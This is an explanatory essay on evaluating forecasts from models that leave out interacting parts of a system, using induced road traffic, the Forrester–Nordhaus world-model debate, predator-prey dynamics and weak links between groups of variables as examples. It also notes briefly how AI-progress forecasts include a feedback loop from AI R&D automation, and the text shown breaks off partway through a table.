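# Judging forecasts from models that leave out interacting parts of a system

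## What simplified models leave out and how that misleads

A forecasting model is a set of equations or rules that turns assumptions about a system today into a claim about its future. Weather services, transport ministries, central banks and AI researchers all rely on such models, and every one leaves out most of the system it describes. This usually does little harm. But when an omitted part affects the parts that remain, a model can match the historical record closely and still give wrong forecasts when something changes. Judging a forecast largely means working out what the model leaves out and whether that could change the forecast.

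### The road that fills up again

Suppose planners want to know what adding lanes to a congested motorway would do. The simplest model spreads today's traffic over more lanes and estimates the new speed from a curve that relates speed to crowding. With 10 per cent more lane length and the same number of vehicles, each lane carries about 9 per cent less traffic. Because the model holds traffic fixed, it always predicts that extra lanes will make journeys faster.

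But drivers respond to new road capacity by driving more. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, compared highways and traffic across 228 US metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Their preferred estimate is an elasticity of 1.03, so 10 per cent more interstate lane length causes about 10.3 per cent more vehicle-kilometres, leaving traffic per lane almost unchanged.

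Causation could also run the other way, with governments building roads where they expect traffic. Duranton and Turner dealt with this by predicting each city's present highways from three old maps: a 1947 plan for the interstate network, the railways of 1898, and the routes of exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850. A railway company in 1898 is unlikely to have anticipated the commuting of the 1990s, so the share of the network that the maps predict should be independent of present demand. Simpler methods gave 0.86 when comparing cities and 1.00 when comparing changes over a decade. The 1.03 estimate has a standard error of about 0.11, so the data cannot settle whether new lanes leave a highway slightly emptier or slightly fuller, but relief on the scale that the fixed-traffic model predicts looks very unlikely. The evidence for other major urban roads is weaker, with estimates between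 0.67 and 0.89 and no usable old maps, but even 0.67 would reduce that 9 per cent fall in traffic per lane to about 3 per cent. Strong Towns' *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion*, an advocacy group's summary of later research, also reports elasticities near one for Japan and for 545 European cities.

Duranton and Turner attribute 19 to 29 per cent of the new traffic to trucks, 9 to 39 per cent to households driving more, 5 to 21 per cent to people moving to the city, and at most 10 per cent to vehicles switching from other roads. These ranges are wide, and the low ends add up to a third of the total while the high ends add up to nearly all of it. But most of the traffic they account for is new driving, which planners call induced traffic.

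A *component* is a part of the real system that a model may represent. In the road example, components include the lanes, vehicles, haulage firms and housing stock. A *feedback* is an effect of a quantity on itself that runs through other components. For example, shorter journeys attract more drivers, whose extra traffic makes journeys longer again. The *model boundary* separates what the model computes, what it takes as given and what it excludes. An *exogenous input* is a quantity that the modeller supplies and that nothing in the model can change. The fixed-traffic model computes speed, takes the number of trips as an exogenous input and excludes housing. It cannot include the feedback between journey times and traffic because that feedback crosses the model boundary.

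Modellers have legitimate reasons for holding travel demand fixed. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) acknowledges that a fixed table of trips is implausible over 20 or 30 years or for a very large project. But it says that a model with responsive demand, though more accurate, is harder to calibrate, that is, to tune until its output matches observations.

Sometimes a paper discusses a feedback that its model's equations leave out. *Effect of car-centric social norms on traffic congestion in a compartmental model* (2026) begins with a simple model of car traffic that can settle into either a congested or an uncongested state. The congested state vanishes above a certain capacity, which seems to support building more. The paper then points out that new capacity can raise demand, which calls for more capacity, which raises demand again. But demand is a parameter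 in the simple model, so it doesn't rise with capacity unless someone changes it by hand.

### Doubtful numbers and missing equations

*Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the numbers in a model whose equations are assumed to be correct. *Structural uncertainty* is doubt about the equations themselves, including which components and links they should include. *Structural error* is the actual difference between the equations and the system's behaviour, whether or not anyone suspects it.

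Forecasters often use Monte Carlo simulation to express uncertainty about a model's parameters. They draw each uncertain parameter at random from a range they find plausible, run the model, and repeat this thousands of times. They then treat the spread of the results as a probability distribution for the output.

Now apply this to the road. Let journey time be

t = t₀ [1 + a(Q/R)ᵇ]

where t₀ is the time on an empty road, Q is traffic, R is lane length, and a and b are positive numbers that describe how crowding slows vehicles. Nobody knows a and b exactly, and Q ten years from now is a guess. So draw all three at random ten thousand times, and in each draw compare the road with and without the new lanes. The wider road is faster in all ten thousand, because raising R while Q stays put can only shrink Q/R. The printout shows a 100 per cent probability of shorter journeys. Wider ranges for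 a, b and Q would change the size of the saving and never its sign. The missing equation is something like Q = kRᵖ, with k a constant and p (the elasticity) near one, and no draw of a, b and Q contains it.

The fixed-traffic model is the special case p = 0, so adding p to the model and giving it a range turns structural doubt into parameter doubt. This is worth doing where possible. Putting a crude version of an omitted component into a model to see whether the conclusion changes is called an *add-back test*. It works only for links that somebody has thought of, and nothing in the original ten thousand runs indicated that p was needed.

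Næss, Nicolaisen and Strand (2012), in *Traffic Forecasts Ignoring Induced Demand*, appraised a proposed road in a congested part of Copenhagen twice, with and without induced traffic. Including induced traffic lowered the estimated time savings, worsened the environmental effects and considerably reduced the ratio of benefits to costs, even though the model covered only short-term responses and left out changes in land use and public transport. The result is sensitive to induced traffic because time savings make up most of the benefits in such appraisals. In an appraisal of another Danish motorway, they made up 84 per cent. VTPI, a Canadian transport research institute, quotes a 1994 warning from a British advisory committee that omitting even a little induced traffic can inflate a scheme's estimated economic value.

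Baldissera Pacchetti (2020), in *Structural uncertainty through the lens of model building*, discusses a claim by the philosopher Roman Frigg and colleagues that even the slightest structural error in a nonlinear model compromises the probability forecasts that decisions need. If so, no amount of work on a climate model's parameters would make its probabilities reliable. Baldissera Pacchetti does not dispute that the problem is serious, but argues that its severity depends on the question, and that one can often explain why a model is reliable at some scales and not at others. The road example fits that view, since the fixed-traffic model fails on only some questions. There are also statistical methods that allow for structural error, but they need evidence from outside the equations.

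### Noise, level shifts and parts that respond

Some omitted parts only add noise. A crash or a snowfall changes traffic that day, but such events roughly average out over a year. A model that omits them gives a sound central forecast but too narrow a range around it.

Other omissions make forecasts too high or too low by a roughly constant proportion. Suppose a traffic survey misses delivery vans, which add a steady tenth to the flow. Calibration will usually correct most of the error, and a comparison between two road plans loses little accuracy because both forecasts omit the same vans. The omission matters when the forecast is of the absolute amount of traffic, or when the proportion of vans changes.

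Other omitted parts respond to the quantity being forecast, as drivers respond to journey times. Leaving these out is dangerous, partly because the error may not show up in tests against past data. The fixed-traffic model will reproduce past journey times quite well if it is given the observed traffic for each year, because those counts already include the drivers' reactions. A *backtest*, which runs a model from a past date and compares its output with what happened, can therefore look excellent if it uses the observed counts. A road that does not exist yet has no observed counts, so the planner has to supply a figure, and today's is wrong because the new road will change the traffic.

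The size of the error depends on the strength of the loop. Let d be the direct effect of some change, and suppose that each unit of the total effect returns through the feedback as g further units. If the system settles, the total effect T satisfies T = d + gT, and so

T = d/(1 − g).

Leaving out the responding part amounts to setting g to zero. For congestion, g is strongly negative. At g = −9, only a tenth of the direct saving remains. In a self-reinforcing loop, g is positive, and the result becomes very sensitive to g as it approaches one. A value of 0.5 doubles the direct effect, 0.8 multiplies it by five, and 0.9 multiplies it by ten, so a modest error in g can distort the result more than a large error in d. When g is one or more, the formula no longer applies, because the effect keeps growing until something outside the equation stops it.

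Climate models cannot represent individual clouds, so modellers use a simplified formula for the combined effect of many. One influential formula for cumulus clouds assumes that the clouds adjust quickly to surroundings that change slowly. Baldissera Pacchetti notes that such a formula works only under particular atmospheric conditions, and that greenhouse gases alter those conditions. The formula can therefore become less reliable as the climate warms.

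Whether a forecast can safely leave out a component can depend on how far ahead it looks. In earlier work that Duranton and Turner cite, 10 per cent more road raised a city's population by 1.3 per cent over ten years and 2 per cent over twenty. A forecast of next spring's traffic can therefore ignore migration, but a forecast for two decades ahead probably cannot. There are formal conditions under which a model may omit a slow or weak part.

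Ignoring the additional drivers that a new road attracts can also make the project look worse than it is. On an uncongested road, such as the motorways that Denmark built in northern Jutland around 2000, these drivers benefit and delay hardly anyone. Næss and colleagues point out that leaving them out in such cases probably understates the benefits.

### Adequate for what?

Scientists usually know from the outset that some of a model's assumptions are false. Parker (2020) therefore argues in *Model Evaluation* that they should test whether a model is adequate for a purpose, rather than try to confirm the model itself. In the sense most relevant to forecasting, a model is adequate if a given kind of user, using it in a given way and in given circumstances, is very likely to achieve that purpose.

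Her examples show that whether a model is adequate depends on its purpose. A climate model that treats the ocean as a motionless slab cannot show how ocean dynamics will change, and an evaluator can reject it for that use after reading its description. A coarse model of the Rhine delta may serve well for ranking water policies over the rest of this century, a task that benefits from a model fast enough to compare many options. Climate scientists apply the same reasoning to their own models. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference abstract, they gave some models in the recent CMIP6 collection less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

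Most forecasts give the direction of a change, a ranking of options, a date, or a full probability distribution. Leaving out noise makes only the distribution wrong. An omission that shifts the forecast's level usually doesn't change the direction or ranking, but it can make a date badly wrong. If traffic grows by 2 per cent a year and the starting count is 10 per cent too low, the model will predict that the road fills up about five years later than it does. If the omitted part responds to changes in the rest of the system, any of these forecasts can be wrong.

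A crude model may be good enough to compare options, as people often claim, if what it omits affects the options alike. Two routes of equal capacity through the same district are an example. But when the choice is between widening a road and charging drivers to use it, a model that holds traffic fixed biases the comparison towards widening. Such a model also predicts that a new bus service will leave roads emptier, whereas Duranton and Turner found no evidence that public transport reduces traffic, presumably because other drivers take up the space.

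A model can also get the right answer through *compensating errors*, two or more mistakes that cancel out in the data used for checking but may not cancel out elsewhere. Parker allows that such a model can be good enough for a purpose, provided the errors cancel systematically across the uses that matter.

### Forecasts and projections

Unlike an unconditional forecast, which is a claim about what will happen, a projection is a claim about what would happen given certain inputs. For example, climate scientists project the warming that would follow from a particular path of emissions. Projections are hard to check because researchers may publish several for the same period and, as Parker notes, at most one of the assumed scenarios will come about.

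When a model holds an input fixed, it is also worth asking whether the projected outcome would change that input. The projection "If traffic stays at today's level, the new lanes will shorten journeys" may be sound, but traffic won't stay at that level once the lanes are built. Næss and colleagues found the same flaw in a 2008 report by a Danish government commission, which assumed that traffic would grow at a fixed rate however slow the roads became. That assumption exaggerates how congested the roads would be if nothing were built, and so makes new roads look more necessary than they are. Forecasts for individual roads fit the pattern. In *Do Planners Get it Right?*, Welde and Odeck (2011) found that Norwegian forecasts for toll-free roads were generally below actual traffic, and suggested that planners may have ignored induced traffic, though low forecasts could have other causes.

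The same question applies to models that forecast advanced AI. These models usually include computing power, algorithms, human researchers and *AI R&D automation*, which means AI systems doing part of the work of developing better AI systems. Many combine the first two into *effective compute*, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so five times the hardware and twice the efficiency give ten times the effective compute. A common measure of what AI systems can do is the *time horizon*, the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a two-hour horizon at 50 per cent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. AI R&D automation creates a feedback loop in which better systems speed up research, research improves algorithms,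 and better algorithms produce better systems. The loop reinforces itself, so g is positive. Chip factories, power supply, investors and regulators also affect AI development, and a model may hold them fixed or exclude them, although any of them might change in response to rapid progress.

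## Listing what the forecast needs and what the model lacks

The missing equation in the road model was easy to find because planners already had a name for induced traffic. With an unfamiliar model, a reviewer has to search for missing parts, and the order of the search matters. A long dispute about a model of the whole world shows most of the steps.

In 1971 Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, published *World Dynamics*, which presents a computer model of how population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources affect one another until the end of the twenty-first century. In the model, growth gives way to decline. The economist William Nordhaus, one of the model's main critics, said in an interview in Oltmans's *On Growth* (1974) that it predicted people would be poorer by 2050 than in the 1970s and would face catastrophe from either pollution or hunger by 2070. A team under Forrester's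 former student Dennis Meadows built a larger version, World3, for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which became a bestseller.

Both models use *system dynamics*, a method Forrester founded. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* compares the method's diagrams to the plan of an oil refinery. Tanks hold people or pollution, pipes carry flows such as births and deaths, and valves set each flow according to the levels elsewhere.

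### Write the list first

Before opening the model, the reviewer should list everything that could affect the outcome being forecast. A reviewer who starts with the model's diagram tends to check whether each arrow is right, and can easily do that for a week without noticing that an arrow is missing.

The list can start with whatever moved the forecast quantity in the past. For living standards, Nordhaus cited studies by John Kendrick and Edward Denison, who found that output per unit of input had risen by 1.5 to 3 per cent a year for a century. Inputs include labour, capital, land and natural resources, so the rise must come from better ways of using them, which means technology belongs on the list.

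The list also includes people who would react to the outcome. If copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and firms recycle it or switch to another material. Couples may have fewer children as they grow richer, and governments may tax pollution. For an AI forecast, these people would include investors and regulators.

It helps to note beside each entry which way it would push the forecast. If the conclusion is only a direction, such as "living standards will fall", an entry that pushes the same way can wait. Technology, substitution and falling birth rates all push against Forrester's conclusion, so a reviewer should look for them first.

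### Draw the boundary chart

A *boundary chart* sorts the list into three columns according to how the model treats each entry. For *World Dynamics* it might begin like this:

| Computed | Taken as given | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Land area | Technological progress |
| Capital, such as factories and machines | The initial stock of natural resources, enough for about 400 years at the 1970s rate of use | Prices |
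| Pollution | The curves that link births and deaths to living standards, food, crowding and pollution | Governments' responses |
| Food per person | | Climate change |
| Remaining natural resources | | |

The entries have to come from the model's equations or code, because a book may discuss a component that its equations leave out. The equations can be hard to obtain. In *Lethal Model 2*, his review of *Beyond the Limits* (the 1992 sequel to *The Limits to Growth*), Nordhaus (1992) found no published description of the equations and had to extract them from a computer program that the authors gave him.

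The middle column deserves as much suspicion as the last one. Nordhaus later built DICE, a model of the economy and the climate. Fiddaman (1995), in *Formulation Experiments with a Simple Climate/Economy Model*, criticised it for treating population growth and emissions-reduction technology as exogenous. If that technology follows a fixed path, a carbon tax in the model cannot speed up the invention of cheaper ways to cut emissions, as a real one might.

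The chart does not show whether the links between the computed entries are right. *World Dynamics* computes population, for example, but one of the fiercest arguments about it was over how population growth responds to wealth.

### Three tests from system dynamics

In 1980 Forrester and Peter Senge proposed 17 tests for system dynamics models, and *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling* later drew on them for a guide to checking models of infrastructure. In *Model Validation in System Dynamics* (1994), Barlas gives a logical sequence for testing and distinguishes tests of structure, tests of behaviour that reveal flaws in structure, and comparisons with patterns in real data. The comparison with data should come last because a model with the wrong structure can still reproduce the past, as the road model does when someone feeds it the observed traffic counts. Modellers often neglect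 all of this, and in *Formal aspects of model validity and validation in system dynamics* (1996) Barlas criticises the field for making little explicit effort on validity. Three of the field's standard tests are especially useful for finding missing parts.

In the *boundary-adequacy test*, the reviewer checks whether each important entry is in the column of the chart that the question requires. A model fails if something outside the first column would respond to the forecast outcome strongly enough to change it. In *World Dynamics*, whose people Nordhaus compared to lemmings, natural resources run down, but nobody pays more for them, recycles them or looks for a substitute.

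In the *structure test*, the reviewer compares the equations, a few at a time, with what people know about the real process. An equation fails if, for example, it creates material from nothing, lumps together things that behave differently, or has people act on information they could not have. Nordhaus raised this kind of objection in his first critique, *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), arguing that in Forrester's equations, doubling both the blast furnaces and the ore fields would quadruple the output of pig iron. The chemist Ugo Bardi, who defends Forrester in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018), replies that Nordhaus looked at one equation alone and that the others correct it. That reply seems weak, because if other equations happen to offset absurd results from the production equation, the model relies on compensating errors. Running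 the full model with both stocks doubled would show whether the errors cancel at all.

In the *extreme-condition test*, the reviewer sets an input far outside its normal range and checks whether the result still makes sense. A factory with no workers should produce nothing, and a population with no food should not grow. The road formula can be tested this way too. It is t = t₀[1 + a(Q/R)ᵇ], with a = 0.15, b = 4 and units in which Q/R is 1 when the road is full. At ten times that traffic, a journey that takes ten minutes on an empty road takes more than ten days. The result is absurd because the fixed-traffic model assumes every driver still sets out, when real drivers would stay at home. This single run reveals an omission that ten thousand random draws from plausible ranges did not.

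### Compute what the model implies

A model's results often imply other quantities that the modeller never calculated. Suppose a model has traffic growing by 3 per cent a year for 60 years, to nearly six times its current level. If people now drive for an hour a day, and the population and average speeds stay the same, they will have to drive for almost six. The most useful implied quantities to check are those with a known limit or a good historical record, such as hours in the day, land area, energy use or shares of income. Some models of AI progress also fail this check.

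Nordhaus applied it to *Beyond the Limits*, which described a sustainable world with an industrial output of $350 per person a year. The book equated this output with South Korea's in 1990 and suggested it could support the material comforts of Europe. Nordhaus took industrial output to mean roughly gross national product (GNP), the total income of an economy. On that reading the figures were impossible, because income per person in 1990 was $7,190 in South Korea and $20,170 in the rich countries of the OECD, the latter about 58 times the book's figure.

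Meadows told Nordhaus that he had misread the passage, and that the $350 referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus converted this to about $1,230 at 1990 prices. Since consumption was around 65 per cent of GNP, that figure implied a GNP of about $1,900 per person, still too low by a factor of 11. He added that the model does not include the production of consumer goods. His objection still held, but the correction made the discrepancy five times smaller, which is a reason to settle units and definitions before declaring a result impossible.

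### Put the missing part back

The add-back test works best when the crude version of the missing component depends on a single number. The reviewer raises that number from zero until the conclusion flips, then compares the value at that point with the evidence. In the road example, the new lanes stop helping at p = 1, which is very close to Duranton and Turner's estimate of 1.03.

Changing the numbers already in a model is no substitute for listing what it lacks. The *Limits* team tried doubling the stock of natural resources, doubling farm output and removing the limits from pollution. They reported that collapse was by far the most frequent outcome in thousands of runs. Nordhaus objected that these runs did not change the assumptions that produced the decline. Some arithmetic supports his objection. If use grows by 4 per cent a year, a stock that would last 400 years at today's rate of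 use lasts only about 71 years, and twice the stock lasts about 87.

In 1973 Nordhaus had put missing components into a simplified copy of Forrester's model. His 1992 paper contains a cleaner version of the test, short enough to follow by hand. Output depends on labour, capital, land and natural resources. Land is fixed, capital grows in step with output, and people use up a constant fraction of the remaining resources each year. Output per person then grows at the rate

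g = [h − (1 − ω − δ)n − λμ] / (1 − δ)

where h is the rate of technological progress, n is population growth, and μ is the fraction of remaining resources used each year. The weights ω, δ and λ are the percentage increases in output from 1 per cent more labour, capital and resources respectively. The term with n is the drag from sharing limited land and resources among more people, and λμ is the drag from depletion.

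Nordhaus uses ω = 0.6, δ = 0.2, λ = 0.1, population growth of 1 per cent a year and depletion of 0.5 per cent a year. The two drags are then 0.2 and 0.05 percentage points. With no technological progress, output per person falls by about 0.3 per cent a year, or 27 per cent over a century. It grows if h exceeds 0.25 per cent a year. In developed countries, h has historically been 1 to 2 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, output per person rises to about two and a half times its initial level in a century.

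Along with technology, Nordhaus added the assumption that capital and labour can always replace scarce resources, which follows from keeping the weights in his formula constant. If every unit of output instead needs some minimum amount of natural resources, λ rises towards one and the other weights fall towards zero as resources dwindle. With those limiting values, the formula's threshold rises from 0.25 to 1.5 per cent a year, which is in the middle of the historical range. Continued growth therefore depends on how far substitution can go as well as on technology. Nordhaus accepts this, calling the question empirical and granting that critics would have gone too far if they had claimed that decline was impossible.

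Another problem is that Nordhaus's formula is a stand-in for the original model. Without technology it produces a gentle decline, not a collapse, so it lacks the delays that make World3 overshoot its limits. Lane (2019), in *New truths begin as heresies*, a history sympathetic to Forrester, complains that Nordhaus never properly addressed the dynamic side of the work. Where possible, an add-back test should use the model under review.

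Adding a component can also turn growth into decline, so a reviewer who adds back only the components that favour growth will end up forecasting growth. Nordhaus's formula ignores pollution, so he adds a pollutant that builds up in proportion to output, that nature removes slowly, and that causes a catastrophe above some level. His example is carbon dioxide, and he puts the catastrophe at a doubling of its concentration, which would take about 600 billion extra tons of carbon. If carbon stays in the air for about 120 years, nature removes 5 billion tons a year at that level. About two-thirds of emissions go straight into the atmosphere, so the world could emit 7.5 billion tons a year without passing that level, compared with the 6 billion it emitted when he was writing. If emissions per unit of output never fell, the world economy could grow by only another quarter. Nordhaus notes that nobody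 had shown any of these assumptions to be realistic.

### The reply from MIT

The strongest part of the reply by Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, concerns population growth. By Bardi's account, Nordhaus had plotted birth rates against GNP for several countries, alongside a curve he called Forrester's assumption, in which population grows faster as people become richer. The curve looked incompatible with the data, but it came from a single equation that held food, crowding and pollution constant, and all three vary between real countries. When Forrester and his colleagues ran the whole model, its birth rates changed with GNP roughly as the data did.

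The reply is right that nobody should compare one link with data in which everything else also changes, so Nordhaus's chart did not refute the model. But this does not show that the link is correct. In the model, extra wealth by itself tends to speed up population growth, meaning births minus deaths, so if growth slows as countries become richer, something that accompanies wealth must be slowing it. Nordhaus believed that affluence itself slows it. Both explanations can fit the same countries, but they lead to different predictions for a world that is rich, clean and uncrowded. The reply also does not undermine what Nordhaus found when he changed the assumption. In his simplified copy of the model, a population that stayed level or slowly shrank became richer than any before it.

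The argument about population also has no bearing on technology or prices. Lane offers a defence that might cover those, insisting that the studies never made forecasts and instead offered insight into how such a system behaves. But *The Limits to Growth*, in a passage that Nordhaus quotes, confidently projected that without major change in the present system, "population and industrial growth will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". Technological progress was already part of that system in 1972, so the projection should have included it.

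The dispute undermines Forrester's claim that collapse is the normal result of present trends, because that claim depended on leaving technology out and on how population growth responds to wealth. His most general claim, that physical growth cannot continue for ever, still stands. Allen (1975) examined two modified versions of the model in a RAND paper, *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, and also concluded that Forrester and Meadows had overstated the model's value for policy.

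### What later data can show

Several researchers have compared the *Limits* scenarios with what happened. These comparisons test World3, not the closely related model in Forrester's *World Dynamics*. Turner (2008) found that data for 1970 to 2000 compared well with the "standard run", a business-as-usual scenario that ends in collapse. Turner reached the same conclusion in 2012 with ten more years of data.

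Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared data with four scenarios from a later version of World3. Two scenarios fitted best: one in which pollution causes a collapse, and one called "comprehensive technology", in which growth also stops but the decline is moderate. The original business-as-usual scenario came next. A scenario in which humanity turns away from material consumption fitted worst, although the differences were rarely large. Nebel and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, suggest that Herrington's results may differ from Turner's partly because the two used different versions of the model and slightly different measures.

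It is impressive that a model from 1972 still resembles the data at all, and the match counts against the charge that the model had no connection with reality. But the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse*, Herrington's own summary, explains that several variables differ much between scenarios only after 2020, so she could not choose between the two scenarios that fitted best. One of them assumes far more technology than the other, which is what Forrester and Nordhaus had disagreed about. Half a century of data had not settled their disagreement, because all the scenarios look similar until growth ends.

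The technology scenario also shows a weakness of add-back tests, because the result depends on the form in which the reviewer adds the component. Technological progress lets growth continue indefinitely in Nordhaus's formula, but growth still halts in World3, so it is worth trying more than one form. Recalibrating the model to recent data, as Nebel and colleagues did, may improve its later projections, but its fit to those data is then weaker evidence because it partly results from the tuning.

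### Parts that nobody listed

Lane points out that climate change appears in neither *World Dynamics* nor *The Limits to Growth*. It was also not among the three main changes Nordhaus asked for in 1974. Yet a 1970 scientific study, which Nordhaus cites in his later paper, had already identified it as a potentially important global problem. A few atmospheric scientists might have added climate change to the list if they had seen it.

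Modelers might still have been unsure which way climate change would affect their forecast. In a memoir quoted in Conversable Economist's *Nordhaus Reflects on Technology and Climate Change* (2024), Nordhaus recalls that the first study of the economics of climate change examined cooling. Including a broad component in a model partly guards against this uncertainty. World3, for example, has a general pollution variable, so Herrington can treat greenhouse gases as part of it.

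No procedure can guarantee a complete list. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, meaning establish that it is true. One reason is that natural systems are never closed, so influences from outside the model can always enter, and scientists have only incomplete access to them. Another is that different models can produce the same results. It is a fallacy to conclude that a model is correct because it matches the data, since an incorrect model might match too. They allow that agreement with observations can confirm a model, but only partially.

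The argument is sound, but reviewers can still test models. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, notes that some writers think models can only be invalidated. Even that would be useful. A planner can reject the fixed-traffic model for crowded roads because it fails the extreme-condition test, without a complete list of what affects traffic. Passing a test can also justify more confidence in a model for a stated purpose. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, argues that no single test is enough and that confidence has to come from many.

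How strongly passing a test suggests that a model is adequate depends on how often inadequate models would pass too. Suppose a reviewer thinks a model has an even chance of being adequate for some purpose, and that an adequate model would certainly pass. If nine in ten inadequate models would also pass, a pass raises the probability that the model is adequate only from 50 to 53 per cent. If only one in ten would, the probability rises to 91 per cent. On the question of whether growth will end in collapse, World3's match with the data is close to the first case, because scenarios with a sharp collapse and scenarios with a moderate decline fit the data equally well.

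## Working out whether a missing part can be ignored

A boundary chart can easily show twenty missing parts when a reviewer has time to add back only two or three. The reviewer therefore needs a quick way to estimate how much error each omission causes in the forecast. Rough estimates of two quantities are usually enough. The first is how much the missing part would change if the forecast quantity changed, and the second is how much that response would in turn change the forecast quantity.

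### Prey without their predators

A small example from ecology shows what can go wrong. N prey and P predators share a valley, and their numbers change at the yearly rates

N' = rN(1 − N/K) − aNP

P' = P(eaN − m)

Here r is the growth rate of the prey when they are few, K is the number of prey the valley's food could support without predators, a is the hunting rate, e is the number of new predators produced per prey eaten, and m is the predators' death rate. In this example, r = 0.5, K = 1,000, a = 0.01, e = 0.1 and m = 0.2. Predator numbers hold steady when births match deaths, which means eaN = m, so the number of prey, N, must be m/(ea) = 200. Prey numbers then hold steady if there are (r/a)(1 − N/K) = 40 predators.

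Suppose an ecologist has never noticed the predators. Every annual count finds 200 prey, so the ecologist uses a standard model of a population limited only by food, N' = rN(1 − N/C), and sets C to 200, which fits the counts perfectly. Then irrigation raises the valley's food supply by half, so the ecologist raises C by half and forecasts 300 prey. But the prey equilibrium, m/(ea), does not depend on K, so the prey end up at 200 again, while the predators increase to about 43.

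Knowing about the predators would not help if the ecologist treated them as an exogenous input. With P fixed at 40, the first equation balances at N = K(1 − aP/r), which is one-fifth of K. Raising K to 1,500 would again give a forecast of 300.

The error also takes a while to show. In the full model, the prey climb to about 220 over the first five years, so an ecologist who checked then would find more prey, as forecast. The growing number of predators then brings the prey back down, and their number rises and falls around 200 in swings that slowly get smaller, with each cycle lasting about 21 years.

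The prey gain exactly nothing in the end only if the predators never interfere with one another. If the predators also fight over territory, which adds a term −cP² to the second equation, extra food does leave extra prey. But with c = 0.001 the prey rise only from 238 to 242, while a model that keeps the predators at their old number forecasts 357.

### Measuring the lost feedback

The same reasoning works for any two quantities near a steady state. Let x be the forecast quantity and y the missing part, with

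x' = f(x, y) and y' = g(x, y).

Four slopes describe how x and y interact. The slope f_x is the change in x' when x rises by one unit and y stays fixed, and f_y is the change in x' when y rises by one unit and x stays fixed. The slopes g_x and g_y are the corresponding changes in y'. Usually f_x and g_y are negative, because each quantity would settle down if the other stayed fixed.

Suppose y settles quickly. Whenever x changes by Δx, y soon moves to the point where y' is zero again, which requires g_x·Δx + g_y·Δy = 0. So Δy = −(g_x/g_y)Δx. The total change in x' is f_x·Δx + f_y·Δy, and substituting for Δy gives x an effective slope of

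f_x − f_y·g_x/g_y.

A model without y has only the first term. The second term is the feedback that the omission loses.

The formula works only if g_y is not zero. In the valley without territorial fights, g_y is eaN − m, which is zero at the steady state, so one has to solve the two equations together, as above.

Now give x a lasting push, such as a permanent rise in the food supply. If y could not move, x would shift by some amount, the direct effect. Once y responds,

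response = direct effect/(1 − L), where L = f_y·g_x/(f_x·g_y).

This is the formula from the road example, with L in place of g. L is how far y eventually moves per unit of x, multiplied by how far x eventually moves per unit of y. A reviewer can often estimate these two numbers separately. In the valley with territorial predators, L is −20, so a small increase in food raises the prey population by only one twenty-first of the direct effect.

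This second formula does not depend on the speed of y, so if the system settles, it settles in the same place whether y is fast or slow. A slow y only keeps the simpler model accurate for longer.

A model without y predicts only the direct effect, and its error, as a share of the true response, is equal in size to L. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in a city's demand for electricity raises the price by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in price cuts demand by 0.2 per cent. Then L is −0.1, and a model that ignores prices overstates the response of demand by 10 per cent. A forecaster who can accept an error of that size can leave prices out.

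Because L is a product, it is small if either link is weak. Rain strongly affects traffic but isn't affected by it, so there is no loop, and a traffic model can safely treat rain as an exogenous input.

When L is large and y settles much faster than x, the model can do without an equation for y's movement, but it needs a rule that gives y for each value of x, not a fixed number. The ecologist Peter Taylor blurs this distinction in an undated essay, *The hidden complexity of simple models*. He allows that the effects of hidden populations may be constant if the modelled populations live on a much longer timescale, as elephants do compared with bacteria. That is possible, but if the bacteria respond quickly to the number of elephants, their effect will vary with that number. Taylor's more important advice is that modellers should demonstrate that their variables are nearly independent of the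 hidden ones, rather than assume it.

### Weak links over long periods

An economist who studies the market for bread ignores hundreds of weak links to other markets. Simon and Ando (1961), in *Aggregation of variables in dynamic systems*, explained why this is often reasonable in *nearly decomposable* systems, whose variables fall into groups with substantial links inside each group and very weak links between groups. In the short run, each group behaves almost as if the others did not exist. In the long run, the variables inside a group move together, so a single number can represent each group, and the system's behaviour depends on the slow interactions between groups.

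Suppose two equally large countries each have several towns. Workers move freely within each country, so wages there even out in a year or two. Few people cross the border, so the gap between the two national averages shrinks by only 1 per cent a year, with both averages moving equally. One average starts at 100 and the other at 200. A model of the poorer country alone predicts that its average wage will stay at 100. After five years the true figure is about 102, so the prediction is still close. After 70 years it is about 125, and it eventually approaches 150.

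Weakening the link would only postpone this error. If the gap closed by 0.1 per cent a year, the poorer country's wage would still approach 150, though over many centuries, because nothing inside the country pulls its average wage back to 100. In the earlier formula, L equals one however weak the link is, because the link is the only thing that moves either average. If domestic forces instead removed a tenth of any departure from 100 in the poorer country and from 200 in the richer one each year, the original border link would raise the poorer country's wage to only about 104.5, however long one waited. So a reviewer should compare a link with whatever pulls the modelled part back to its own level, and should be especially suspicious of trends that accumulate without any natural level, such as a stock of knowledge or a debt.

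Later work made the result more precise. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) related the accuracy of the approximation in systems with a random element to the strongest link between groups and to properties of the groups themselves. Simon and Ando's result is for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes, but *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale* (Fisher, 1963) found that similar results hold for the long-run behaviour of prices in one kind of nonlinear model. Fisher's finding does not cover systems with thresholds, where a weak link might tip a group from one state into another.

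### When a loop nearly sustains itself

A strong negative loop shrinks the response and also makes it easier to predict. A strong positive loop does the opposite, as a small error in L shows:

| L | Response, as a multiple of the direct effect | If L is really 0.05 lower | If L is really 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
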